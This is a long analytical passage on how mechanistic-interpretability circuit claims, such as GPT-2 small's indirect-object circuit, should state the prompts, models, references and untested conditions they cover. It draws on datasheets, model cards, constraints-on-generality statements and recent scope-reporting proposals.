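Engineers supplement a written ODD with monitoring and fallback plans. ISO says automated vehicles should have fallback manoeuvres for when they leave the ODD, though its standard 34503 doesn't cover requirements for monitoring the ODD's attributes. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle should detect when the ODD's conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, for example by handing control back to a human driver. A reader who applies a published circuit to a prompt the claim doesn't cover gets no such warning.

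A detector could help check whether a prompt falls within the conditions a claim covers. If the conditions are explicit, a short program can count the tokens and names in the prompt and report which limits it exceeds. If they are hard to define, a statistical detector could measure how far the model's activations are from those on the tested prompts.

Such a detector would still miss some novelty inputs. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if engineers could detect these inputs during operation, they would already have included the relevant feature among the ODD's parameters. A statistical detector may pick up differences that nobody listed, but it can miss a prompt that looks ordinary by its measure and still makes the model use a different mechanism. Because the detector has to work outside the claim's tested domain, it needs a wider domain than the claim and must be tested on inputs from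 outside the claim's domain, as an uncertainty estimator must.

The detector's usefulness also depends on what it monitors. Suppose it flags 95% of prompts outside the tested domain and wrongly flags 5% of those inside. If 100 of an application's 10,000 prompts are outside, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms would be right. On ordinary web text, almost everything is outside a domain of 15 templates. The detector would flag nearly every text, mostly correctly, but this would only confirm that the tested domain is narrow.

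A reader can check a circuit more directly by measuring its faithfulness on the new prompt. This tests the claim itself, while a detector tests only whether the prompt resembles earlier ones. Driving a car into fog to find out whether it works there is unsafe, but running a circuit on one more sentence does no harm. Finding a suitable comparison input is difficult, though, because ordinary text doesn't come with a template that shows which words to change.

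## What can be borrowed from dataset documentation and generality statements?

If researchers record how they built their comparison inputs, readers can more easily build suitable ones when testing a circuit on new prompts. Machine-learning researchers have standard forms for such records, which they fill in when they release a dataset or a model. Psychologists have proposed a short statement of the people and situations to which authors expect a finding to extend.

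### Forms for describing data and models

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) presents a form for documenting language data. Authors describe the language variety and the speakers, and explain which texts they included and why, both in the original collection and in any later selection from it. Bender and Friedman argued that this would make claims about how results generalize more precise. They revised the form after a workshop in 2020, and Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide V2* (2021) covers the new version. For a set of templates, the "speaker" is the researcher who wrote them, which is worth recording because one person's habits can shape the whole set.

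In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed a form for documenting any kind of dataset, named after the sheets that come with electronic components. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the form has over fifty questions, ranging from why the dataset was created to how it is maintained. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, unlike those on the NeurIPS checklist. Many of the datasheet questions concern consent, privacy or pay, and authors can skip these if a program generated the sentences in their dataset.

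Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A model card has nine sections, including one on the evaluation data and one on the metrics. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) notes that developers also use the metrics section to explain how they calculated each measurement. The most useful idea for circuit papers is probably the breakdown of results by group. Developers report how well a model works for different groups of people, and researchers could likewise report a circuit's faithfulness for each template.

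These three documents are mostly prose, which a program can't easily read. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a machine-readable format. Common machine-learning software can load a dataset directly from its Croissant description (*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, 2024). *Croissant Baker* (2026) divides the description into four parts: general facts (such as the license), the list of files, the fields in each record, and details such as which examples are for training and which are for testing. For a prompt set, the fields could be the clean prompt, the comparison prompt, the template number and the name order. A short program could then count the prompts per template.

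### Four datasheet questions for the indirect-object prompts

The table answers four of Gebru and colleagues' questions, slightly shortened, for the prompts that Wang and colleagues used to measure GPT-2 small's performance.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the dataset a sample? If so, what is the larger set, and is the sample representative of it? | 100,000 of the roughly 100 million prompts that 15 templates in two name orders allow; nobody has checked how well the templates represent other English sentences about giving |
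| What was the sampling strategy? | researchers wrote the templates, and a program filled the slots from fixed word lists |
| Was any preprocessing done? | only words that are a single token, so that positions line up |
| Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used? | testing claims about longer names, or about sentences in which both names occur twice |

The first question has two possible answers because a templated prompt belongs to two larger sets. One is the set of all prompts the generator can produce, which the sample represents well if the words are picked at random. The other is the set of all English sentences that pose the same task, of which the templates are only 15 hand-picked examples. An author could truthfully answer for the first set and leave out the second, which matters more for a claim about the task. A datasheet for prompts should therefore include a separate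 question about each set.

A less obvious question that also fits is about relationships between instances, such as links between people in a social network. In a prompt set, these relationships are which prompts share a template and which comparison prompt goes with each clean prompt. Readers need to know which prompts share a template to calculate the uncertainty across templates. Another question is whether the dataset's creators saved the raw data, which for a filtered prompt set means the prompts that the filter removed.

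Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because filling them in is meant to make authors think about their choices. For prompts, a program should count the tokens, since it does so more reliably than a person, but only the authors can decide which larger set they mean. They shouldn't need fifty questions for this. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* includes full datasheets for three popular datasets but uses a shorter format for many more, because full datasheets took too much work. Gebru and colleagues also warn that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains or that the dataset measures what it is supposed to.

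### Constraints on generality

Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) propose in *Constraints on Generality (COG)* that every empirical psychology paper include a COG statement in its discussion section. They distinguish the population a study sampled from, such as the students in one university's subject pool, from the target population, which might be all adults. For a circuit, these correspond to the tested domain and the claimed domain. The method section already describes the sampled population. In the COG statement, authors identify the target populations for their participants, materials and procedures, and use evidence or theory to justify generalizing to them. They also mention the historical context if the effect might depend on it.

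Simons, Shoda and Lindsay give the example of bridge players who expected to do better than they did, even though they accurately remembered their earlier scores. Simons and colleagues expect the same of people who regularly play other games of skill against the same group, because researchers have found similar overconfidence in many kinds of people and tasks. They add that the pattern might hold only for games that also involve luck, and that a direct replication would need, among other things, players who range from near-novices to experts.

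Because nobody can list every condition that might matter, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay ask authors to state the known limits and those that experts in the field would suspect, then add a standard sentence saying they have no reason to believe the results depend on anything else. This makes the statement permissive, in the sense used for operational design domains. In a circuit paper, that assurance would be hard to justify unless the authors had first addressed the sentence frame, the comparison inputs and the other details that have changed findings before.

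A COG statement for the indirect-object circuit might read: "We expect these heads to account for GPT-2 small's choice between the two names in any English sentence of up to 30 tokens that names the giver twice and the receiver once. We base this expectation on 15 templates. We assume that heads outside the circuit are set to their average output over sentences with three other names. We have not tested names longer than one token."

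A constraints on generality (COG) statement includes a prediction that others can test, while a datasheet only records what the researchers used. If the circuit fails on a newspaper sentence that meets the conditions in the COG statement, the statement is wrong, but the datasheet for the 15 templates is still correct.

That prediction also helps settle whether a later study is a replication. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) argues that this is often impossible to determine afterwards, because people can interpret differences in procedure flexibly. For example, the indirect-object circuit's score varied widely when Miller and colleagues retested it with other procedures. Wang and colleagues hadn't specified which procedures should give a similar score, so readers can take the new scores either as failed replications or as answers to a different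 question.

One objection is that journals reward broad claims, so an author who limits a claim is at a disadvantage. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay reply that a COG statement protects authors from later embarrassment, and that the disadvantage disappears if a journal requires the statement from everyone. Editors, not individual authors, would have to introduce that requirement.

### How often do people fill in the documents?

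Two studies surveyed the documentation on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models and datasets. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined model cards, and *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined dataset cards, which serve a similar purpose to datasheets.

| | Model cards | Dataset cards |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the data | October 2022 | March 2023 |
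| Repositories | 74,970 | 24,065 |
| With a card (for datasets, a non-empty one) | 32,111 (42.8%) | 7,433 (30.9%) |
| Share of downloads that these account for | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| Attention to limits | 17.4% of cards have a section on limitations | in the 100 most downloaded, 2.1% of the text is about social impact, biases and limitations |

The figure for datasets would be 58.2% if it included empty cards, which make up almost half of the files. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% of cards had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% for datasets with no downloads.

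Model developers described training far more often than testing. 74.3% of the model cards had a section on training, and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Of these evaluation sections, 37.8% described the test data, which is the part of a model card closest to a circuit paper's description of its prompts. So only about 6% of all cards had an evaluation section that described the test data (0.154 × 0.378 = 0.058). This estimate is rough because Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect sections and a statistical model to detect topics. They also found that the share of cards with a training section was rising over time, while the shares with evaluation and limitations sections were falling.

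Automation can get more sections filled in. About 85% of the sections on environmental impact came from tools that build a model and write part of its card. A tool could also fill in a circuit paper's model version and token counts, but not its claimed domain. The order of the questions may matter too. When Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheets in companies, product teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when they had their own section, so the researchers spread those questions across the other sections. Authors might likewise be more willing to answer a question about untested prompts if it directly followed one about tested prompts.

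Both counts are now more than three years old. The number of models on the platform was doubling every 22 weeks and the number of datasets every 18 weeks, so most of today's cards were probably written after the counts were made, and the percentages may have changed a lot.

There is guidance on writing COG statements but little evidence that researchers use them. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology publishes *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section*, so at least one professional body supports the idea. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* analyzes the method sections of 661 psychology articles published between 2021 and 2023. As its title suggests, psychologists still describe even their samples inconsistently, years after Simons, Shoda and Lindsay proposed COG statements.

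### Do the documents improve conclusions?

Liang and colleagues tested the effect of model cards by writing detailed ones for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took one person about 40 minutes. In the first batch of 26 models, average weekly downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the control group. In the second batch of 16, they rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. Documentation may therefore attract users, but the experiment didn't measure whether people chose more suitable models or drew better conclusions from them.

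A dedicated section may lead authors to list more limitations. *What Limitations Are Reported in Short Articles in Social and Personality Psychology?* (Clarke, Schiavone and Vazire, 2023) found that, in a sample of 440 articles from one journal, those with a limitations section reported 2.6 limitations on average, while those without reported 1.2. However, authors who think more about limitations may also be more likely to write such a section, and a longer list doesn't mean that the main claim is narrower.

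In *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024) provide more direct evidence about wording. They checked 533 studies from four leading medical journals for claims that went beyond the people studied. Of the 335 articles that mentioned limits on how far their results generalize, 175 (52%) still contained at least one such claim, compared with 110 (56%) of the other 198. This difference could be due to chance.

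This result is observational and concerns ordinary remarks about limitations, not COG statements. Cautious sentences with "may" also counted as generalized claims, so authors who mentioned limits might have softened their claims without lowering the count. Still, we would expect a larger difference if stating limits in one part of an article reliably made its conclusions narrower.

Authors rarely gave the grounds that a COG statement requires. Only 29 of the 285 articles with generalized claims gave a reason why the results might apply to people in other countries. Asking for grounds would therefore add something that remarks about limitations typically lack.

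Journal policy may influence how broadly authors word their claims. In *The Lancet*, 83.7% of articles contained a generalized claim, compared with 19.1% in *JAMA*. *JAMA* instructs authors to avoid overgeneralization, whereas *The Lancet* asks them for a general interpretation of their results. Peters and colleagues suggest that these instructions help explain the gap, though the journals also differ in their authors, editors and formats. If they are right, interpretability conferences might reduce overgeneralization more with a rule about the wording of abstracts than with a separate limitations section.

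Most of the generalized claims were generics, meaning present-tense statements without a quantifier such as "most" or "75%". Peters and colleagues point out that "mosquitos carry malaria" counts as true although fewer than 10% of mosquitos carry it. "These heads perform indirect object identification" is a generic about prompts, and a reader can't tell whether it refers to the average prompt, most prompts or all of them.

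We don't yet know whether more careful wording leads researchers to agree more often about what a result shows. SIPS's *Steps to Improve the Reproducibility of Conclusions in the Social Sciences* (2025) proposes an experiment in which researchers would judge the same kind of results paired with either a general or a qualified conclusion.

### One prompt set, many claims

People reuse datasets, so one datasheet can serve many studies. But a claim about a circuit also depends on what researchers do with the data. For example, GPT-2 small answers nearly all of the MIB benchmark's color questions incorrectly, so they are a poor choice for finding out how it succeeds at the task, but they may be suitable for a model that answers most of them correctly. The answer to the datasheet's question about uses to avoid therefore depends on the model.

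Adding a model card would identify the model but not the experiment. A head's measured effect also depends on the reference used to replace its output, as in the earlier three-value example. If researchers replace the output with zero, the reference isn't a dataset, so a datasheet has no place to record it.

A COG statement comes closer because it covers procedures, which can include the intervention, the reference and the metric. The part about participants is harder to adapt. Psychologists usually test many people and can estimate how much they differ. A circuit study often tests one model, which is more like a study of one person, so its results don't show how much other models would differ. Authors can limit their target population to that one set of weights, but then readers can't use the statement to predict results for any other model.

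Gebru and colleagues recommend updating the datasheet whenever the dataset changes. If someone corrects a template in a shared prompt set, the new datasheet describes the corrected prompts, but the evidence for an earlier circuit still comes from the old ones. A paper that relies on a shared datasheet should therefore name the version of the dataset it used.

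## What scope statements have been proposed, and what would a complete one say?

Datasheets and constraints on generality statements weren't designed for circuit experiments, and interpretability researchers have begun to propose their own rules and formats. These proposals differ considerably in what authors should report, and none covers every factor that changed a finding in the experiments described earlier.

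### A fixed format for scope

Mechanistic Validity is a website with a framework for evaluating claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M". Its pages on claims and verdicts list no author, and there doesn't seem to be an accompanying paper. Its taxonomy page lists the last update as 16 May 2026. An evaluator using the framework writes a verdict that lists which kinds of evidence a claim has and which it lacks, and doesn't give an overall score.

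The rule about inputs is in Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion V5 — Scope Honesty*, which treats any claim without explicit restrictions as an overclaim. Among its examples are a finding in GPT-2 small that becomes "Transformers implement X", and a finding on 15 templates that becomes "The IOI mechanism" (IOI is short for indirect object identification). Every verdict therefore has to include a scope line with four parts:

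1. **Model:** name and size.
2. **Task:** name and prompt distribution.
3. **Evidence conditions:** ablation methods, number of prompts, seeds and checkpoints.
4. **Not tested:** the dimensions that nobody has investigated yet.

The site's example is about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. It specifies 200 sentences from the held-out part of a named dataset, three seeds, and zero ablation at one MLP. It leaves other models and other families of prompts untested, as well as whether the effect is specific to the task.

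The format fits in a few lines, and most papers lack its last part, but some of its fields are too loose. "3 seeds" presumably means three runs of the analysis, since OpenAI released only one set of GPT-2 small weights, but a reader could take it to mean three trained models. "Zero ablation" needs no further description, but an author could also write "mean ablation" without saying which inputs went into the mean. That omission matters for the indirect-object circuit, because *Certified Interventional Fidelity* found that results for such circuits in GPT-2 small are sensitive to the distribution of interventions. The format also has no field for prompt length and doesn't specify whether a "prompt distribution" includes the templates.

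Other Mechanistic Validity pages use the scope line. In *How to Write a Verdict Statement*, it comes last in a six-part verdict, after the criteria that the claim meets, partly meets or leaves open, and a list of experiments that would strengthen it. In *How to Audit a Claim*, reviewers check that the scope line is complete and add any missing restrictions.

For the highest verdict, "validated (within scope)", authors also have to test the boundary of their claim. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* requires them to report specific inputs or conditions on which the mechanism demonstrably fails, which should lie just outside the claimed scope. Its example is a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, with the mechanism's failure on multiplication as the boundary test. Multiplication seems far outside the scope of a network that only learned to add. For the indirect-object circuit,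 a closer test would be the prompts with the added sentence "Mary had a good day".

The site's accounts of other people's papers need checking. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the indirect-object circuit gives 87% both for the logit difference that the circuit recovers on its own and for the drop from ablating the circuit, but the second figure doesn't follow from the first. The case study also says the analysis is restricted to GPT-2 small, although Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium.

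### The extraction procedure

A complete scope line can still omit a detail that determines the result. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) give an example where that detail is how a program breaks ties.

The researchers trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next step of short logic proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A program generated the proofs from fixed rules with random names, so the researchers knew which rules each proof needed. They then compared circuits from two models after reinforcement learning, an ordinary one and one in which 75% of the weights had to be zero. For each circuit, they counted the connections through each attention head and kept the ten heads with the most.

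The two sets of heads had a mean Jaccard index of 0.666, which corresponds to eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had equal counts, and the program broke ties by taking heads in the order it listed them. If 100 heads tie for the last eight places in both models, this rule picks the same eight both times. When Sheng and Fu kept the same circuits and counts but chose at random among tied heads, the index fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head on average. On examples where the models narrowly missed the right answer, the same change lowered the index from 0.554 to 0.027.

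A separate analysis scored individual weights and had no ties at the cutoff. It found a head overlap of 0.00585, about what random selection would produce (0.00534). This result supports the low figure, though the analysis measures importance differently.

Sheng and Fu also show why an overlap needs a random baseline. When they extracted a circuit twice from the same model, the overlap index for groups of connections was 0.78 to 0.80. This was only slightly higher than the 0.75 to 0.77 that random selections of the same size reached in the sparse model.

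They conclude that a circuit study should state:

- which graph it reports;
- the extraction rule and pruning threshold;
- the scoring and tie-breaking rules;
- the random baseline;
- whether it represents a head's queries and keys (which together determine where the head attends) as one node or two;
- the level at which it compares circuits, such as heads or connections;
- any control checks that limit the interpretation.

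Prompts, templates, length and model variant aren't on the list, perhaps because the experiments held the task fixed and varied the extraction. However, the appendix has a table that would make a good model for scope statements, because it lists the coverage of each piece of evidence separately. One finding is that the training conditions with the largest gains on multi-rule proofs also have the most components that the single-rule circuits lack. The table shows that this comparison covers five sparsity levels and three training seeds. It also shows that the test in which Sheng and Fu ablated those extra components covers fewer models, four from a single seed, with 200 examples for each of five tasks. The effect is clear in the sparse model, where accuracy on multi-rule proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed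 at 99.5% or higher.

*FlyHack* (2026) studies a network whose wiring follows a map of the connections in a fly's visual system. It finds that the circuits vary with how the researcher represents them and with which trained copy of the network is examined. It ends with a shorter list, recommending that claims state the model family, the intervention, the circuit representation and the trained solution. Like Sheng and Fu's, this list omits the inputs.

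### Guidelines that the community can revise

Lan and colleagues argue that it is too early to fix a list, and propose developing one through a process they call continuous reviewing. Researchers would post replications, negative results, partial results and criticisms on a shared platform, where others could comment on them or continue the work at any time. Much of this material already exists in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers rarely find it.

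Guidelines would come from these discussions. Someone would propose a rule, such as "use test X", on its own page and link to experiments that support it. Others could argue against it, perhaps because a small follow-up experiment showed a flaw in the test. Professional auditors could consult the page when choosing their standards. Lan and colleagues compare the resulting guidelines to MIAME, a set of minimum reporting rules that lets biologists interpret and reproduce one another's experiments on gene activity.

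Their paper gives a few high-level guidelines as examples. For activation patching, where the choice of comparison prompt can change the outcome, they suggest trying several prompt distributions and recording how the results vary. To prevent cherry-picking, they suggest evaluating on random or full slices of the data and reporting negative cases. An author who followed these guidelines would have most of the material for a scope statement, though they are more about how to run experiments than what the statement should include.

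Lan and colleagues also propose software that tracks which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on and warns a claim's followers when one of them turns out to be false. This would suit scope statements, because they can go out of date. When Wang and colleagues published the indirect-object circuit in 2022, they couldn't have listed the failures that other researchers found in 2024. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform depends on active users and they haven't gathered any yet.

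### Testing whether the claim transfers

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, an abstract on the website of the ICML conference, proposes to test the reach of a claim directly. The pipeline, called Predict–Intervene–Validate, has three stages:

1. **Predict:** derive a prediction from the mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and test it on models that played no part in developing it.
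2. **Intervene:** change the mechanism at several strengths, with controls, and report the effect sizes and possible confounds.
3. **Validate:** freeze all the settings and check whether the claim holds under different conditions.

Bugaud tried it on Elman networks, an early type of network that reads a sequence step by step, with a claim about parts of their internal state that don't vary with the input. Across 300 new models, the registered prediction had an AUC of 0.97. At the threshold chosen in advance, 97.8% of the positive predictions were right, and they included 92.0% of the true cases. The claim also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their registered thresholds, which shows that the procedure can also reject claims.

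The third stage tests the claim as well as the model. This matters because the bracket-matching transformers described earlier still handled new patterns well when their simplified versions did not. Bugaud's pipeline is for claims about a population of models, so it doesn't apply directly to a study of one set of weights, but a researcher could adapt it by treating templates as the population. The researcher might register the prediction that the 26 heads reach a faithfulness of 0.8 on at least 95% of templates from a named corpus, and only then draw the templates.

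Registration also keeps authors from choosing a scope to fit their results. Suppose a circuit fails on 5 of 20 templates, and the authors then describe the other 15 as their scope. The statement is accurate, but a reader will take 15 out of 15 as stronger evidence than it is. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim that misses a numerical bar set in advance "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". Authors may still have good reasons to narrow a claim after a failure, but they should then report the five templates as known failures.

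### What each proposal requires

The table compares the proposals on six details. Bugaud's column follows the abstract.

| | Mechanistic Validity | Sheng and Fu | Lan and colleagues | Bugaud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | distribution and number | no | random or full data, with negative cases | no |
| Templates | only if the author counts them as part of the distribution | no | no | no |
| Model variant | name, size, checkpoint, seeds | no | no | tests on held-out models |
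| Length | no | no | no | no |
| Reference | ablation method and location, but not the inputs behind a mean | no | several sets of comparison prompts | no, though it asks for proper controls |
| Untested conditions | yes, by name | only checks that limit the interpretation | no, though it asks for tests on held-out distributions | no, though it requires a transfer test |

Only Mechanistic Validity provides a format for a statement about inputs. The others have different aims, so a "no" in their columns doesn't necessarily mean their authors consider the detail unimportant. None of the four proposals has a field for prompt length, and none calls for stating the claimed domain separately from the tested one and justifying the difference.

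### A completed statement for the indirect-object circuit

The statement below, assembled for this discussion, adds the missing fields to the Mechanistic Validity format. Wang and colleagues did not write it, but its entries come from their paper, and "blank" marks what the paper doesn't specify.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | 26 attention heads detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name to the output |
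| Model | GPT-2 small; numerical precision blank |
| Metric | logit of the right name minus logit of the repeated name, averaged over prompts |
| Prompts | 100,000 generated prompts for the model's performance; more than 200 prompt pairs for tracing connections |
| Templates | 15, each in two name orders, printed in the appendix; faithfulness for each template blank |
| Words | 100 first names, 20 places and objects, each a single token; frequency in the training data blank |
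| Length | blank; the printed templates are one or two short sentences |
| Intervention | heads outside the circuit set to their average output; all MLPs left running |
| Reference | the same templates with three unrelated names, averaged within each template |
| Result | the circuit's average is 0.46 below the model's 3.56, which gives 87%; tolerance blank |
| Other models | a brief look at GPT-2 medium, with mixed results |
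| Claimed domain | blank; the title and abstract name the task without limiting the sentences |
| Grounds for extending the claim | blank as a separate argument; some tests on other inputs are relevant |
| Known failures | reported in the text, but not as limits on the domain |
| Untested inputs | blank |

Most of the blanks are in the last rows. The paper describes the experiment well but leaves readers to work out how far the claim extends. Here is one way to fill in those rows.

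The **claimed domain** could read, "These heads account for most of GPT-2 small's preference for the receiver's name, on average over English sentences of up to 30 tokens that use single-token names and name the giver twice and the receiver once." The 30-token limit is a judgement based on the short templates, and "on average" is there because the evidence is a mean score.

The tests with random tokens and longer openings give some support for extending the claim to new sentence frames, because they suggest that some of the heads don't depend on the exact wording. But neither test covered the whole circuit, and later studies found that circuits in GPT-2 small differ between the two name orders and can depend on the template. The extension is therefore a prediction that still needs to be tested.

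**Known failures.** Wang and colleagues reported the first two of these, and later studies added the others.

- If the receiver's name also occurs twice, the model prefers the wrong name on 23% of prompts.
- After some sets of heads are knocked out of both the circuit and the full model, their scores differ by up to 3.09, so the circuit is incomplete.
- Miller and colleagues found that the circuit misses on many single prompts, and that its score can exceed 100% or fall below 0% under other reasonable procedures.
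- Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found pairs of ordinary prompts that differed only in their names, but on which the circuit's output was far from the model's.

The original study did not test the whole circuit on sentences from a corpus, on names of several tokens, late in a long document, or in a fine-tuned version of the model.

The last two failures on the list involve only inputs inside the claimed domain, but they belong in the statement because they depend on the intervention or the comparison prompt and limit what the 87% means. The statement also needs a date, because a 2022 version would have had only the first two failures.

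### One sentence for an abstract

An abstract has no room for 15 fields. For this circuit, it could say:

"On short sentences from 15 templates, 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small reproduce 87% of the model's average preference for the indirect object over the repeated name when the other heads are held at their average outputs over sentences with three unrelated names."

This is longer than "These heads perform indirect object identification in GPT-2 small", but it gives the model, templates, metric, result and reference, and makes clear that the figure is an average. It omits the MLPs and the known failures, which are in the full statement. If the abstract has even less space, the clause about the other heads could move to the main text. The words "from 15 templates" should stay, because they are short and correct the most likely misreading.

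### Boilerplate and false assurance

Authors may copy the same phrases from one paper's scope statement to the next. The Mechanistic Validity site's three examples in this format show how this could happen. They cover two different tasks, but all list other model sizes and other prompts as untested, in nearly the same words. Almost any circuit study could list "cross-prompt-family" as untested, and readers can't learn from it which prompts are likely to cause trouble.

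Lin and Liu would rely on reviewers to catch boilerplate under their disclosure norm, but that works only if reviewers have the time. Fields that a stock phrase can't fill would be more dependable, such as the circuit's faithfulness on each template, or, of the prompts on which the circuit fails, the one closest to the tested prompts. The medical studies described earlier suggest that the sentence in the abstract matters more than a table at the back of the paper.

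Even a statement without boilerplate could give readers too much confidence. Lan and colleagues warn of "a false sense of rigor when a study passes a checklist", and want any standard to be one consideration among many when judging research. Sheng and Fu's result illustrates the danger, because a paper could have described its prompts, models and comparison inputs perfectly and still reported a head overlap of 0.666 that came from the order of a list.

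A reviewer who only checks that every field has an entry will also miss false entries. The scope line in the Mechanistic Validity example lists zero ablation at the layer 8 MLP. The site also has a worked verdict on the same MLP, with the same task and number of prompts, which says that nobody has run an ablation. These may be separate illustrations, but both lines contain the required kinds of information, so a completeness check wouldn't reveal the difference.

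Linking each entry to a file of prompts, the script that produced a score, or something else a reader can inspect would let readers check it. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could trace a claim's sources and rerun its code, with people checking the agents' output for mistakes. It would also help to keep the statement purely descriptive, because a conference badge for completing it could encourage readers to trust the badge instead of checking the entries, even if it also gave authors a reason to fill them in.

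### Freedom for early work

Interpretability is a young field, and strict rules could discourage unusual experiments. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the field's scope and standards as still evolving. Lan and colleagues agree that it was good for the field to start out free-form, but think researchers now have enough experience to begin setting standards. They want guidelines to cover only the minimum, and they oppose adopting any audit system before it has been tested and refined in practice.

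The objection is stronger against rules about which experiments to run than against rules about how to describe them. Requiring tests on 59 templates would rule out a lot of exploratory work, but writing "one template, one model, nothing else tested" takes only a line. Lin and Liu make a similar distinction for their norm, which applies only to papers that use causal language, so authors can avoid it by describing their findings without such terms. An exploratory paper could likewise report what happened on its prompts and make no claim about a wider domain.

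Authors can fill in the template list and the precision from their code, but reporting faithfulness on each template takes more analysis, and adding a second reference takes more runs. If "not tested" is always an acceptable entry, nobody has to run an experiment to complete the statement. But if reviewers penalized such entries, authors would learn to leave them out.

### When a narrow statement says too little

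The opposite risk is that authors claim only what they tested and readers conclude that the mechanism goes no further. As described earlier, circuits for rare and common words largely worked on each other's prompts, and the steps of the indirect-object algorithm stayed stable in Pythia models while individual heads changed roles. If those papers had stated only their tested domains, they would have left out the results most useful to someone with a different prompt or model.

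Mechanistic Validity states that a restricted scope "is not a weakness". Its page on the highest verdict treats a wider scope as a new claim that needs its own validation. This rule protects readers from unsupported generalizations, but applied strictly, it would leave authors unable to predict anything. But the site's scope criterion lets authors generalize further if they acknowledge that they are speculating. Separate fields for the tested and claimed domains also let authors make a broad prediction without presenting it as a result.

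How narrow a scope statement should be also depends on what the claim describes. Sheng and Fu found almost no overlap between the heads of their two models once they broke ties at random. Yet in the pair of examples they illustrate, attention in both models selects a position, a small group of components copies information from it, and later MLPs raise the score of the right proof step. One pair can't show that the models share an algorithm, but it shows that a claim about ten particular heads may need a different scope statement from a claim about these three stages. An author who suspects that the stages transfer and the heads don't can state a separate scope for each claim and say which claim the experiments tested.
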